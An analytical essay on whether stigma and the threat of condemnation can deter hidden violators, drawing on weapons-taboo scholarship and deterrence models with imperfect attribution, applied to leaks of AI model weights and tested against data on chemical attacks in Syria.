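# Can stigma restrain the release of AI model weights when the source is hidden? Evidence from chemical attacks in Syria and from leaked models

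## What is stigma-based restraint, and why might it need a known violator?

Stigma-based restraint means that people, companies or governments refrain from an act because they or others consider it disgraceful. The best-studied cases come from war. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them (quoted in Tannenwald 2005, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*). Most governments have shunned poison gas since the First World War, though Iraq used it in the 1980s and it was used again in the Syrian civil war. Political scientists call these prohibitions weapons taboos, and think governments observe them partly because they expect condemnation for breaking them.

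Condemnation needs a target, but the violator's identity may be disputed or unknown. In Syria, both the government and its opponents denied using gas. When someone posts the weights of an AI model (the file of numbers that lets anyone run it) online without the owner's permission, that person may never be identified. A taboo can restrain people in several ways, and whether stigma still works in such cases depends on which of them is involved.

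### Norm, taboo and stigma

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds that such a prohibition is a belief about behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Fifty years without a gas attack would not prove that a norm exists, since the generals might have had no use for gas. After the attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argued that a norm can stay valid despite a violation, and that what matters is how violators justify themselves and how everyone else responds.

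A taboo is a norm so strong that people feel breaking it is out of the question, whatever they might gain. Tannenwald lists its marks as absoluteness, unthinkingness and taken-for-grantedness, together with an expectation that something awful will follow a breach. Her later article adds the idea of a "bright line" between use and non-use, where using even one small bomb puts you in a different world. She concedes that the nuclear taboo is unusual, because when she wrote in 2005 international law did not explicitly ban using the bomb, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep it for the time being and prepare to use it. (The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans its use, but only for the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has.) In her view the prohibition counts as a taboo largely because political and military leaders think and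 talk of it as one.

Stigma is lasting social disgrace, and it attaches both to an act and to whoever is known to have done it. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose 1963 book *Stigma* dealt with people whom others shun for some "deeply discrediting" attribute. Weapons can carry stigma too: Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asks why gas, among countless inventions in weaponry, bears a mark of moral illegitimacy. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, carries Goffman's idea over to states and breaks the imposing of stigma into four steps, which may come in sequence or all at once:

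1. Others label a difference ("rogue", "pariah").
2. They tie the label to a stereotype.
3. They separate "them" from "us".
4. The labelled party loses status and suffers discrimination.

Her example of a process that stalls is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt people think they are. The index labels countries and affects how much aid they get, but she does not count that alone as full stigma.

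People can label a weapon, but the fourth step, loss of status, requires a particular state, firm or person that has status to lose. General disgust at gas does not harm the man who ordered a gas attack until somebody connects him with the attack.

### Three routes to restraint

Fear of retaliation in kind does not fully explain why armies have refrained from using chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that the United States did not gas Japanese soldiers dug into the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, although Japan posed no threat of chemical retaliation and gas would have been very effective there. They list other wars in which armies refrained without facing that threat, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They conclude that the non-use of chemical weapons cannot be explained without the odium attached to them. But odium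 can work through the actor's own revulsion, fear of disgrace, or other people's refusal to help, and not all of these depend on knowing who the violator is.

**Revulsion** works inside the actor, so it does not require an observer. An officer who finds gas abhorrent will not order its use even in secret. But the actor must have absorbed the taboo, and Tannenwald says that countries need not all have done so to the same degree.

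**Disgrace** can restrain an actor who feels no revulsion. A government may think gas a good weapon and still not use it because it expects sanctions, isolation or trials. This restraint depends on identification, because the government weighs those penalties by the chance of being found out. In one mechanism Tannenwald describes, treaties and international bodies raise the burden of proof by adding places where a government would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that can deny the act does not have to defend it.

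Research on the nuclear taboo could mostly ignore the problem of a hidden violator. Tannenwald's four cases (Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War) all concern American decisions, and nobody would have wondered who had dropped an atomic bomb on North Vietnam. The source of a gas attack can be less clear. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on a much older taboo against poison, which soldiers associated with treachery and invisibility. People have long objected to poison partly because the poisoner can hide.

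Goffman distinguished the discredited, whose stigma others already know about, from the discreditable, whose stigma would discredit them if it came out. A secret violator is in the second position. Adler-Nissen's typology covers accused states, which she finds cope with stigma in three ways. West Germany after 1945 accepted the stigma and worked to become normal again. Austria accepted the moral categories but denied that they applied to it, and Cuba treated the stigma as a source of pride. A state's response depends on how far it shares the norm and on its resources, and Adler-Nissen notes that very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming.

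So a known violator is not enough. Iraq was known to be using gas in the 1980s, yet Price says governments relatively ignored it. An article in The Conversation claims instead that every use of chemical weapons since the First World War met with immediate outrage, which is hard to square with Price's account of Iraq. Both agree that horror at Iraq's attacks, including the one on Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, helped to produce the treaty banning the weapons. In The American Legion (2013), Price concluded that somebody has to uphold a norm when others violate it, and said that the Reagan administration had played down Iraq's attacks.

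In 2013 Price read the denials from both sides in Syria as a sign of the taboo's strength, because anyone who wants recognition as a legitimate government has to say that it did not use gas. He made a similar remark in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* about earlier users, who helped to mark the weapons as aberrant by refusing to acknowledge what they had done. He seems right about the norm, but the violator supports the rule in public while escaping the penalty for breaking it.

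**Refusal** works through third parties, as when a chemical company declines to ship an ingredient, an ally declines to lend an airfield, or a website takes down a file. These third parties have to recognise what is in front of them, but they don't have to trace a culprit. This draws on what Tannenwald calls the constitutive effects of a taboo, which creates categories as well as forbidding things. Once "weapons of mass destruction" is a separate category from "conventional" weapons, a customs officer can apply it to a crate without knowing who will receive the crate.

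Categories of this kind move governments to act. Price observes that some 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons in Syria had spurred no country to meaningful action, but that a chemical attack on Ghouta with about 1,400 victims did. Washington and Moscow then pressed Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports a common view that the norm survived even though the UN Security Council could not agree on a process for assigning blame for the attack. But the United States, Britain and France were discussing punitive strikes on Syria, so they must have settled on a suspect, at least privately. The norm's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that stigma can restrain without a known culprit.

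Refusal also has gaps, because a supplier or website that refuses only what a taboo covers will let borderline cases through. Tannenwald uses the term "permissive" effects for the way a taboo shields whatever falls outside it. For example, focusing attention on gas and atom bombs may make artillery look acceptable. An E-International Relations article gives the case of incapacitating agents, which states may not use in war but do use in law enforcement. Russian forces used one to end the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, and the gas killed at least 125 hostages. The article argues that such borderline cases get little scrutiny, because a mature taboo discourages people from re-examining its reasons, and that they may weaken the prohibition.

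Suppliers, allies and websites can be identified, and much of their willingness to refuse probably comes from fear of being disgraced themselves. If so, refusal still depends on an identified party, but that party is the intermediary, who is usually much easier to find than the violator.

### General Marshall's proposal

Revulsion can restrain someone even if no one else would find out about a violation, so hidden violators would be less of a worry if revulsion were reliable. The Pacific war, which Price and Tannenwald also cite, provides a test. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, treats the proposal as evidence of how a weapons taboo stops restraining an individual.

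Dolan's argument draws on psychological research into trade-offs and "protected values", which people will not exchange for ordinary goods. Someone offered money, convenience or a quicker victory for breaking a protected value doesn't work out whether the offer is fair, because the offer itself is offensive. A taboo holds in this way only while the goods on the other side are ordinary. But norms can conflict, Dolan argues, as when an international prohibition conflicts with a national obligation. There is then a protected value on each side, and keeping the taboo also means giving up something sacred. The choice becomes tragic rather than unthinkable, and people do make tragic choices. In Marshall's case, the obvious candidate for the competing value is the lives of the American soldiers who would otherwise have had to clear the remaining defenders by hand. People can then consider breaking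 the taboo, and Dolan calls the result a readiness to violate.

The proposal is limited evidence, since it came from one man and the United States did not carry it out. Price and Tannenwald are still right that American forces never gassed the Japanese. But if their chief of staff was willing to use gas, something other than his revulsion prevented it. For the Second World War as a whole, Price and Tannenwald attribute much of the restraint to unpreparedness. They argue that armies were not ready for chemical war, in good part because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. On that reading, the norm had its effect years earlier, on what armies bought and trained for. The historian Ulf Schmidt, whom E-International Relations quotes, thinks the Allies came much closer to a full chemical offensive than scholars have admitted. Japan surrendered in August 1945,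 so nobody can know whether the restraint would have lasted through an invasion.

There is a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, ask whether the nuclear taboo rests on moral or strategic logic. They compare it with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and conclude that the taboo is much more fragile than most analysts understand.

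Revulsion is the one restraint that secrecy cannot weaken, but according to Dolan it fails in people who are convinced they are protecting something of great worth. Someone who leaks an AI model may well be such a person if they believe that knowledge must be free or that a few companies must not control the technology.

### Four findings, and three ways to stay hidden

When people say that investigators have "identified" an attack or a leak, they may mean any of four separate findings.

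| Finding | In a chemical attack | In a release of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The act happened | Blood or soil samples show traces of sarin | The file works, and it is the kind of model its poster claims |
| Where the material came from (source identification) | Impurities match one state's way of making sarin | The file matches one company's model |
| Who did it (actor attribution) | Flight records and bomb fragments point to one air force unit | Access logs point to one employee or recipient |
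| Who is legally responsible | A court convicts a commander | A court holds the uploader, or a careless company, liable |

Each step down the table requires evidence that the step above does not provide. Finding sarin from a government's stock does not show that the government fired it, because rebels may have captured a shell. Flight records may satisfy an investigator even when no court has jurisdiction over the pilot. Legal responsibility can also fall on a party that did not commit the act, such as a company that failed to guard its files. In Syria, separate international bodies handled two of these questions. A fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, investigated whether attackers had used chemicals, and a joint OPCW-UN body was responsible for identifying who had used them.

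Refusal is possible with only the first two findings. A website that wants to keep a dangerous model off its servers needs to know what the file is, but not who made it public. Disgrace requires actor attribution, or at least that enough people believe they know who was responsible, and imprisonment requires the last finding.

Anonymity, pseudonymity and deniability obstruct these findings in different ways. Anonymity means acting without an identity that others can link to the act, as when someone posts a stolen file to a public message board from a borrowed computer and never returns. Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting invented name. Bitcoin's inventor wrote as Satoshi Nakamoto, a name that is now famous although nobody has conclusively shown whose it is. People can blame such a name as well as praise it, while the person behind it goes on with an ordinary life.

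A suspect has deniability when it denies responsibility and nobody can conclusively refute it. Suppose a government's aircraft were over a town on the night gas fell there, and the government replies that rebels released the gas to frame it (a false flag attack). Everyone suspects the government, but its allies have a reason to do nothing.

### Weights, open releases and leaks

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of weights, often many billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's output is good. Training a leading model costs a great deal of money, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, share it and alter it, for example by training it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how customers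 use the model and cut them off, but it cannot recall the weights once others have them.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In a leak, someone publishes them without the permission of the custodian (the company or state that holds the weights and is expected to guard them), as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. A malicious user could do the same things with the weights in either case, but after an open release critics know who decided to publish them. After a leak, the custodian may be the only party publicly identified, and it is accused of carelessness, which is less disgraceful than publishing on purpose.

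Unlike the use of gas, publishing weights is not taboo in Tannenwald's sense. Developers do it openly and with pride, and many researchers regard it as a public good. There is no bright line either, because how capable a model must be before its publication becomes dangerous is a matter of degree, and people disagree about it. Adler-Nissen expects a stigmatised party that does not share the underlying norm to reject it and seek solidarity with others in the same position, and a leaker who thinks weights ought to be public would easily find others who agree. If condemnation fails to restrain leakers, the reason could be that nobody can find them or that too few people think they did wrong. The second explanation mostly doesn't apply in Syria, where even the suspects agreed that using gas was wrong.

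## How sure must identification be before the threat of condemnation deters?

A short inequality from the economics of crime gives a first answer to how likely identification must be to deter an actor, with the actor's scruples counted separately from its fear of exposure.

### The simplest model

An actor gains G from a forbidden act. It bears a private moral cost c, the discomfort of doing something it thinks wrong, whether or not anyone finds out. If others blame it, it suffers S, which covers everything that disgrace brings, such as sanctions, lost allies or a ruined career. The probability that they blame it is p. The actor holds back when

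c + pS ≥ G

Suppose the actor gains G = 10 from the act, would lose S = 100 through disgrace if identified, and has no scruples (c = 0). The threat then deters if the probability of identification, p, is at least 0.1, so even a quite unlikely identification can deter when the loss from disgrace is ten times the gain. If p is only 0.02, S must reach 500. With S at 100, scruples of c = 4 would lower the required p to 0.06. A leaker who thinks he has a duty to publish has a negative c, and at c = −5 the required p rises to 0.15.

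In practice, a heavier penalty cannot always make up for a smaller chance of blame, although it can in theory. Stigma is limited because a government that has lost all its allies has no more to lose. People also hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty on a suspect who may be innocent, so raising the penalty S can lower the chance of blame p.

The probability p is the chance that the people whose condemnation would hurt the actor come to believe it did the act, which may differ from a laboratory's confidence in its result. Suppose a government would lose 5 if its enemies blamed it and 95 if its allies did, and that its enemies are 90% likely to blame it and its allies 5% likely. Its expected loss is 4.5 + 4.75, or 9.25, so the threat of condemnation would not deter it if G were 10. Better evidence would deter it only by making its allies more likely to blame it.

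### When the innocent get the blame too

The inequality assumes that an actor who holds back pays nothing. But a government that never used its gas may still get the blame, because a witness mistook smoke for chlorine or because an enemy staged an attack. Call the probability of this q. Innocence then costs qS on average and guilt costs pS, so only the difference deters:

c + (p − q)S ≥ G

With p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and S = 100, the threat is worth 20 instead of 50. A government with no scruples that stood to gain 30 would now go ahead, even though people blame the guilty party just as often as before.

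This is why a false flag or a rival story helps the guilty even when it persuades only some people. If observers choose sides by loyalty, and half of them blame the government whatever happened, then p and q are both 0.5 and the threat does not deter. It also fails to deter if everybody blames the same suspect every time, because a ruler who expects to be called a poisoner either way faces no extra condemnation for using poison.

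Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, trace the idea that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence to the economist Ivan Png, who applied it to courts in 1986. In their example, a criminal has a 0.5 chance of paying a $50 fine, so committing the crime raises the expected fine by $25. If the court also fines innocent people with probability 0.1, they already expect to pay $5, and committing the crime raises the expected fine by only $20.

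Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the subtraction is right for only one kind of mistake, where a court convicts someone of an offence that never happened, as when a faulty camera records a lawful driver speeding. A court may also convict the wrong person of a real crime. Someone who robs a bank still runs the risk of being convicted of a stranger's robbery, so that risk falls on robbers and honest people alike and cancels out. The objection matters for gas attacks and leaks, where people often agree that the event happened but disagree about who did it.

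Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the guilty one goes free. In their example, the chance of rightful conviction drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the threat is worth $20 again. Lando lists exceptions, such as an offender who frames somebody in the hope that a conviction will end the search. He thinks they matter little for ordinary crime, because many people share a small risk of wrongful conviction. That argument is weak when there are only two or three suspects. Another of his exceptions is a known mugger who expects that if he leaves a victim alone, someone else will commit the robbery and the police will suspect the mugger anyway. A government that expects its enemies to stage a gas attack is in much the same position.

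Another of Lando's exceptions fits stigma particularly well. He notes that a second penalty may hurt less than the first, because a long sentence may damage a reputation no more than a short one. Suppose a government has a 0.3 probability of being blamed for somebody else's attack whatever it does, and would have a 0.5 probability of being blamed for its own. If each round of blame does 100 units of damage, its own attack adds 50 to its expected losses, as Lando's argument implies. If only the first round does damage, its own attack adds 35, because the probability of being blamed at least once rises from 0.3 to 0.65.

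S can also shrink when mistakes are frequent. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* (Mungan 2017) treats a criminal record as a noisy signal of what someone is like. The more innocent people have records, the less an employer can learn from one, and the less stigma it carries. Mungan concludes that when records carry stigma, wrongful convictions reduce deterrence even in the cases where Lando found no effect. A government that persuades people that accusations of gas use are mostly propaganda benefits in the same way, without having to clear itself of any particular attack.

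Some experimental evidence supports the subtraction. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) let participants choose whether to steal from one another, and varied the chances that thieves would escape and that honest participants would be fined. Both errors weakened deterrence, and fining the honest weakened it more. The gap disappeared once the researchers held the expected utility gain from stealing constant. They attribute the gap to risk aversion, because a fine hurts an honest participant more than a thief, who still has the loot. Laboratory theft is very different from gas warfare, but for a cautious actor the simple subtraction probably understates how much false blame weakens deterrence.

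### Delay

Penalties also deter less when they come later. If an actor discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 100 nine years from now weighs as much as a loss of 100/1.1⁹, or about 42, today. If G = 10, c = 0 and there is no wrongful blame, the p needed to deter the act rises from 0.1 to about 0.24. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the threat shrinks from 20 to about 8.5 and no longer deters the act.

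The 10% discount rate is an assumption, and a ruler fighting for survival probably cares much less about the distant future than that rate implies. At 20% a year, a penalty nine years off counts for only 19% of its full size. In Syria, international investigators took years to name those responsible for some attacks. Part of S can come sooner, since journalists and hostile governments may blame a suspect within days. The discount applies to the part that depends on an official finding, such as a trial or an ally's doubts.

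### Several suspects and a noisy signal

So far p and q have been fixed numbers. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) let p and q depend on how the suspects behave and how the victim reasons. They had cyberattacks in mind, but say that the problem also arises in counterinsurgency, where several factions could have carried out an attack.

In their model at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike. Each knows privately how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, which points to the attacker only with some probability. The defender can go wrong in three ways:

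- It raises a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported a Russian intrusion that was really a test by hired hackers.
- It fails to detect an attack, as when Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges.
- It misidentifies the attacker, as when the Pentagon in 1998 attributed to Iraq some intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

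Baliga and colleagues set the defender's loss from punishing an innocent party at 1 and its benefit from punishing at y. They find that the defender strikes when it thinks a suspect is at least 1 − y likely to be guilty. If the benefit is a quarter of the loss, the defender must be at least 75% sure. So condemners may need to be fairly certain of guilt even when a 10% chance of blame is enough to deter the actor. The actor's chance of blame, p, is the chance that the evidence will be strong enough to meet the condemners' threshold. In their model, an attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the increase in the probability of retaliation that an attack would cause. That increase is p − q in the simple model, where q is the chance of punishment when nobody has attacked.

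The main result is that when one suspect attacks more often, the others do too. Suppose North Korea steps up its attacks. After any attack, the defender now suspects North Korea more and everyone else less, so it is less likely to punish Russia for a Russian attack, and Russia attacks more. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Similarly, a rebel group that used gas even once would make a government's denials more believable, and so encourage the government to use gas. If all the attackers doubled their attacks, however, none of them would look less guilty, because suspicion is relative.

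In the model, the actors most likely to be framed are those who attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and imitate. A notorious offender with a recognisable method is the best party to impersonate, so that offender can always claim to have been framed. Baliga and colleagues quote P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman, who argue that outsiders have an incentive to route attacks through Chinese computers, and that this lets Chinese attackers deny responsibility for their own.

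Better attribution does not always mean fewer attacks.

| Change in attribution | Attacks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The defender catches attacks it used to miss and always names the right attacker | Fall | The guilty face more punishment and nobody else does |
| Attacks that used to produce misleading evidence now go unnoticed | Fall | The evidence against other suspects becomes clearer |
| False alarms become rarer | Fall | Any sign of an attack becomes more convincing |
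| Detection improves, and the defender is as good as before at naming whoever it detects | Fall | As with fewer false alarms, a signal more often means a real attack |
| The defender catches more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can rise | Ambiguous cases muddy evidence that used to be clear |
| The defender refines evidence that was already strong enough to bring punishment | Can rise | The absence of the better evidence counts in a suspect's favour |

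Baliga and colleagues give an example of the muddying effect, with Iran as defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and Saudi-looking signals come only from Saudi attacks. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss produce Saudi-looking signals. After such a signal, Iran is now only about 38% sure that Saudi Arabia is guilty, so it stops retaliating, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Iran's confidence that Israel is behind an Israeli-looking signal then falls from 76% to about 62%, so it stops retaliating for those as well. In the new equilibrium both countries attack whenever they can.

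More refined evidence can backfire even with a single suspect. In another example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack comes from a North Korean server without the snippet, American officials reason that a North Korean attack would probably have contained it, so they retaliate less often. North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third. A watermark in leaked weights could have this effect too, even without tracing errors, because once people expect to find one, its absence makes a suspect look less guilty.

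A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. All attackers then attack less, though the defender should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. In one example, the best commitment raises the probability of retaliation after strong evidence from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers it after middling evidence from 0.5 to zero, and the attack rate falls from 1 to 0.25. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn against retaliating against China and Russia after every incident, because this tempts other adversaries to attack and risks punishing the wrong party. Adding a milder form of punishment can also weaken deterrence, because a defender in doubt may use it where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. Statements of grave concern may weaken deterrence in this way by giving a milder option to governments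 that would rather not impose sanctions.

This assumes that the defender would punish the culprit if it knew who it was. In the 1980s, governments knew that Iraq was using chemical weapons and mostly did nothing, so S was small and improving p would not have helped. Condemnation also usually comes from a group, and the group's rules affect both p and q. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares voting rules by their probabilities of true and false retaliation.

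Suppose three states judge independently, and each blames a guilty suspect with probability 0.7 and an innocent one with probability 0.2. Then p − q is about 0.34 if all three must agree, 0.49 if any one of them can act for the group, and 0.68 if a majority decides. Unanimity almost never condemns the innocent (q is 0.008), but it deters least of the three rules and is the closest to a veto.

### Punishing without knowing whom

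The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can also sustain cooperation by threatening everyone, even when its members cannot identify each other. Pei (2023) sets out the argument in *Lecture 16*. Members of the community are randomly paired in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. Players see only what happens in their own pairings and never learn who their partners were.

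In Kandori's model, players cooperate until someone cheats them, then cheat everyone they meet. A player who cheats once gains g, but his victim goes on to cheat others, who do the same, until cooperation collapses and the original cheat suffers too. If players care enough about the future, this prospect keeps them honest from the start. Nobody has to identify the original cheat, because the collapse hurts everyone.

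Innocent players are therefore punished too, since a player who meets one defection punishes all future partners (Deb and González-Díaz 2019). A player who has just met a first defection may also prefer to keep cooperating, because that slows the spread of defection. Kandori's result needs l to be large enough to outweigh this benefit, and Pei points out that in a big community l has to be implausibly large.

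The threat also relies on would-be cheats being patient. In a community of 1,000, a first-time cheat has a 1 in 999 chance of meeting his victim in the next round, so at first he loses almost nothing. A single mistake by anyone can also end cooperation across the whole community. Glenn Ellison partly solved these problems in 1994 with random amnesties, which let cooperation restart and survive rare mistakes. Amnesties help much less if some players always cheat, because then it may be foolish to trust anyone after an amnesty. Fudenberg and Wolitzky note in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise.

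The closest parallel for weights would be a company that responds to an untraceable leak by ending access for every outside researcher. This would hurt honest researchers, but it would hurt the leaker only if he needed access again. If he expected this response and didn't care, the prospect of it would not have restrained him.

Labels are less wasteful. Kandori also showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which others update by fixed rules. The label need not be a legal name. In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), seeing how a partner behaved in two past dealings is enough to sustain cooperation. But cooperation can fail when players control their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players decide which signals about their past to disclose, and those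 who expect to stay long enough almost always defect. An uploader who can drop a bad name and start again under another has similar control over his record.

### Are taboos calculations at all?

An officer who finds gas unthinkable, in Tannenwald's sense, doesn't multiply p by S. On this view, the inequality misdescribes him, and his restraint doesn't depend on how likely identification is.

The term c stands for the part of restraint that is not a calculation. For this officer, c is larger than any G he is likely to meet, so the inequality holds even at p = 0 and secrecy makes no difference. Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* likewise lists guilt separately from shame and from the costs that other people impose. The chance of identification matters only for people whose c is less than G. Marshall's proposal to use gas in 1945 fits too,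 if saving American soldiers made G very large.

I think the reply mostly works, but it treats c and pS as separate amounts that add up, and they may not be separate. Rizzolli and Stanca describe a theft experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch and Christina Strassmair in which participants stole less when detection was unlikely than when the expected sanction was high. The sanction deterred theft as predicted only once it became even more severe. The experimenters concluded that threats can crowd out people's willingness to obey a rule because it is right. A weak threat of exposure could therefore be worse than none, at least for people who would have behaved well anyway.

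The value of c also varies from person to person, and this matters more for weight leaks than for gas attacks. Only a few people can order a gas attack, but any of the many people with access to a model's weights can leak them. If 1,000 people have access and each independently has a 99.9% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody does is about 37%.

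## Did being named change what the Syrian government did?

Within days of the August 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, the United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government. On 24 August 2016, the joint UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed it for chlorine attacks, and in October 2017 for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which took over the job of naming culprits, published its first finding only in April 2020, when the large gas campaigns were over. If public blame restrained the government, attacks should have become rarer after the findings of 2016 and 2017. Checking this requires a dated list of attacks.

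### Counting the attacks

The fullest list of chemical attacks in Syria is in *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), published by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. It accepts 336 of 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. Each accepted report had at least one highly reliable source, such as a medical charity or a UN inquiry, or two independent secondary ones. *Nowhere to Hide* attributes about 98% of the attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. About 90% took place after the August 2013 crisis that led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its declared stocks.

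Lütkefend and Schneider (2020, *Methodology*) could not investigate hundreds of attacks one by one, so they sorted them by type of munition, and then by chemical, means of delivery and region, until a handful of patterns emerged. One pattern was a yellow industrial chlorine cylinder with tail fins, dropped from a helicopter. For each pattern they looked for a well-documented "hinge case", preferably one that an international body had already attributed, and applied the same attribution to the other attacks of that pattern. Where no international body had attributed a case, they did so themselves, using the IIT's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's.

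So the 98% depends on a few judgments, and a mistake in one of them would affect dozens of attacks. A mistake about the cylinders is unlikely, because the rebels had no helicopters. A more serious concern is the dozens of attacks in which nobody could identify the chemical, which the list also assigns to the government.

Other counts are lower. SNHR (2026), a Syrian human rights network, documents 222 attacks and attributes 217 of them to the government. A US statement that HSToday carried in 2021 attributed at least 50 attacks to the government since Syria joined the Convention in 2013. The counts are not independent, since GPPi uses SNHR's data. They differ on how many attacks happened but almost entirely agree on who carried them out.

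Lütkefend and Schneider also suspect that their list misses many attacks in areas held by Islamic State. They say that reporting improved after Ghouta, when foreign donors began to train and equip Syrian medics. Better reporting could explain part of a rise in the figures after 2013, but not a fall.

### Attacks before and after blame

Schneider and Lütkefend list the date of every attack. The table groups the government's attacks by what happened just before them and leaves out three from December 2012.

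| Period | What had just happened | Government attacks | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March to 28 August 2013 | Early attacks, ending with Ghouta | 34 | 6.4 |
| 29 August 2013 to 9 April 2014 | Washington threatened air strikes, then Syria agreed to disarm | 8 | 1.1 |
| 10 April 2014 to 24 August 2016 | The threat had passed, and no international body had yet named a culprit | 194 | 6.8 |
| 25 August 2016 to 6 April 2017 | The joint UN-OPCW inquiry named the government | 48 | 6.5 |
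| 7 April 2017 to 7 April 2018 | The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase | 41 | 3.4 |
| 8 April 2018 to January 2019 | The rebel town of Douma surrendered, and the United States, Britain and France struck | 0 | 0 |

The inquiry's finding of August 2016 made no visible difference to the average frequency of attacks. But attacks had been fairly rare earlier that year, with 19 between January and the finding, and they became two and a half times as frequent after it. The obvious reason for the increase is the battle for Aleppo, which the government was then trying to win. One of the later attacks hit the town of Kafr Zita on 1 October 2016, 38 days after the finding. The IIT attributed it to the air force in January 2026.

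Blaming individuals did not stop the attacks either. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, more than 40 UN member states had blamed Brigadier General Suheil al-Hassan and his associates in air force intelligence for coordinating the first helicopter chlorine attacks. His unit, the Tiger Forces, went on to lead the 2018 offensive against Eastern Ghouta, where helicopters dropped the same kind of cylinder. The attacks also continued after the further finding on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, with 24 more on the list between then and the last one, on Douma in April 2018.

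Force, or the threat of it, has a better record than naming. The steepest drop in attacks while heavy fighting continued came after Ghouta, when the United States was openly preparing air strikes. The list contains no government attack from 29 August to 22 December 2013, and only one sarin attack, in the lowest of its three confidence classes, between Ghouta and December 2016. Syria was handing over its declared sarin ingredients in those years, so the effect of fear is hard to separate from the effect of lacking the means. Syria did not have to surrender its chlorine, which has ordinary uses such as purifying water, although the Convention forbids using it as a weapon. The chlorine campaign began in April 2014, about seven months after the American threat receded.

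Something similar happened after Khan Shaykhun. By GPPi's count, the government had used sarin six times in under four months before the United States struck the airbase on 7 April 2017. None of the 41 later attacks that GPPi attributes to the government involved sarin, as far as anyone could tell. Inspectors later found materials for making a nerve agent among the government's undeclared stocks, so it may not have run out. Chlorine attacks did fall for the rest of 2017, to a little over two a month. But the government had already retaken Aleppo, and during the assault on Eastern Ghouta the rate returned to 6.6 a month. Schneider and Lütkefend write that the strikes of 2017 and 2018 both re-established deterrence, but for 2017 their list supports this only for sarin.

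The lull in chlorine attacks after the strikes of 14 April 2018 could be due to the strikes or to the government's victory in Douma. Douma's surrender, the day after the attack there and almost a week before the strikes, ended the government's last big siege near Damascus. Gas use had peaked during major offensives throughout the war, so a lull after a victory proves little. A better test came in 2019 and 2020, when the government fought two large offensives in Idlib, the province where it had used chlorine most heavily in 2015. The United States accused it of one chlorine attack in that period, in May 2019, and nobody documented a campaign like the earlier ones. That suggests the strikes had some effect, but Turkey had also sent troops into Idlib, and Russia had its own reasons to avoid another round of Western missiles.

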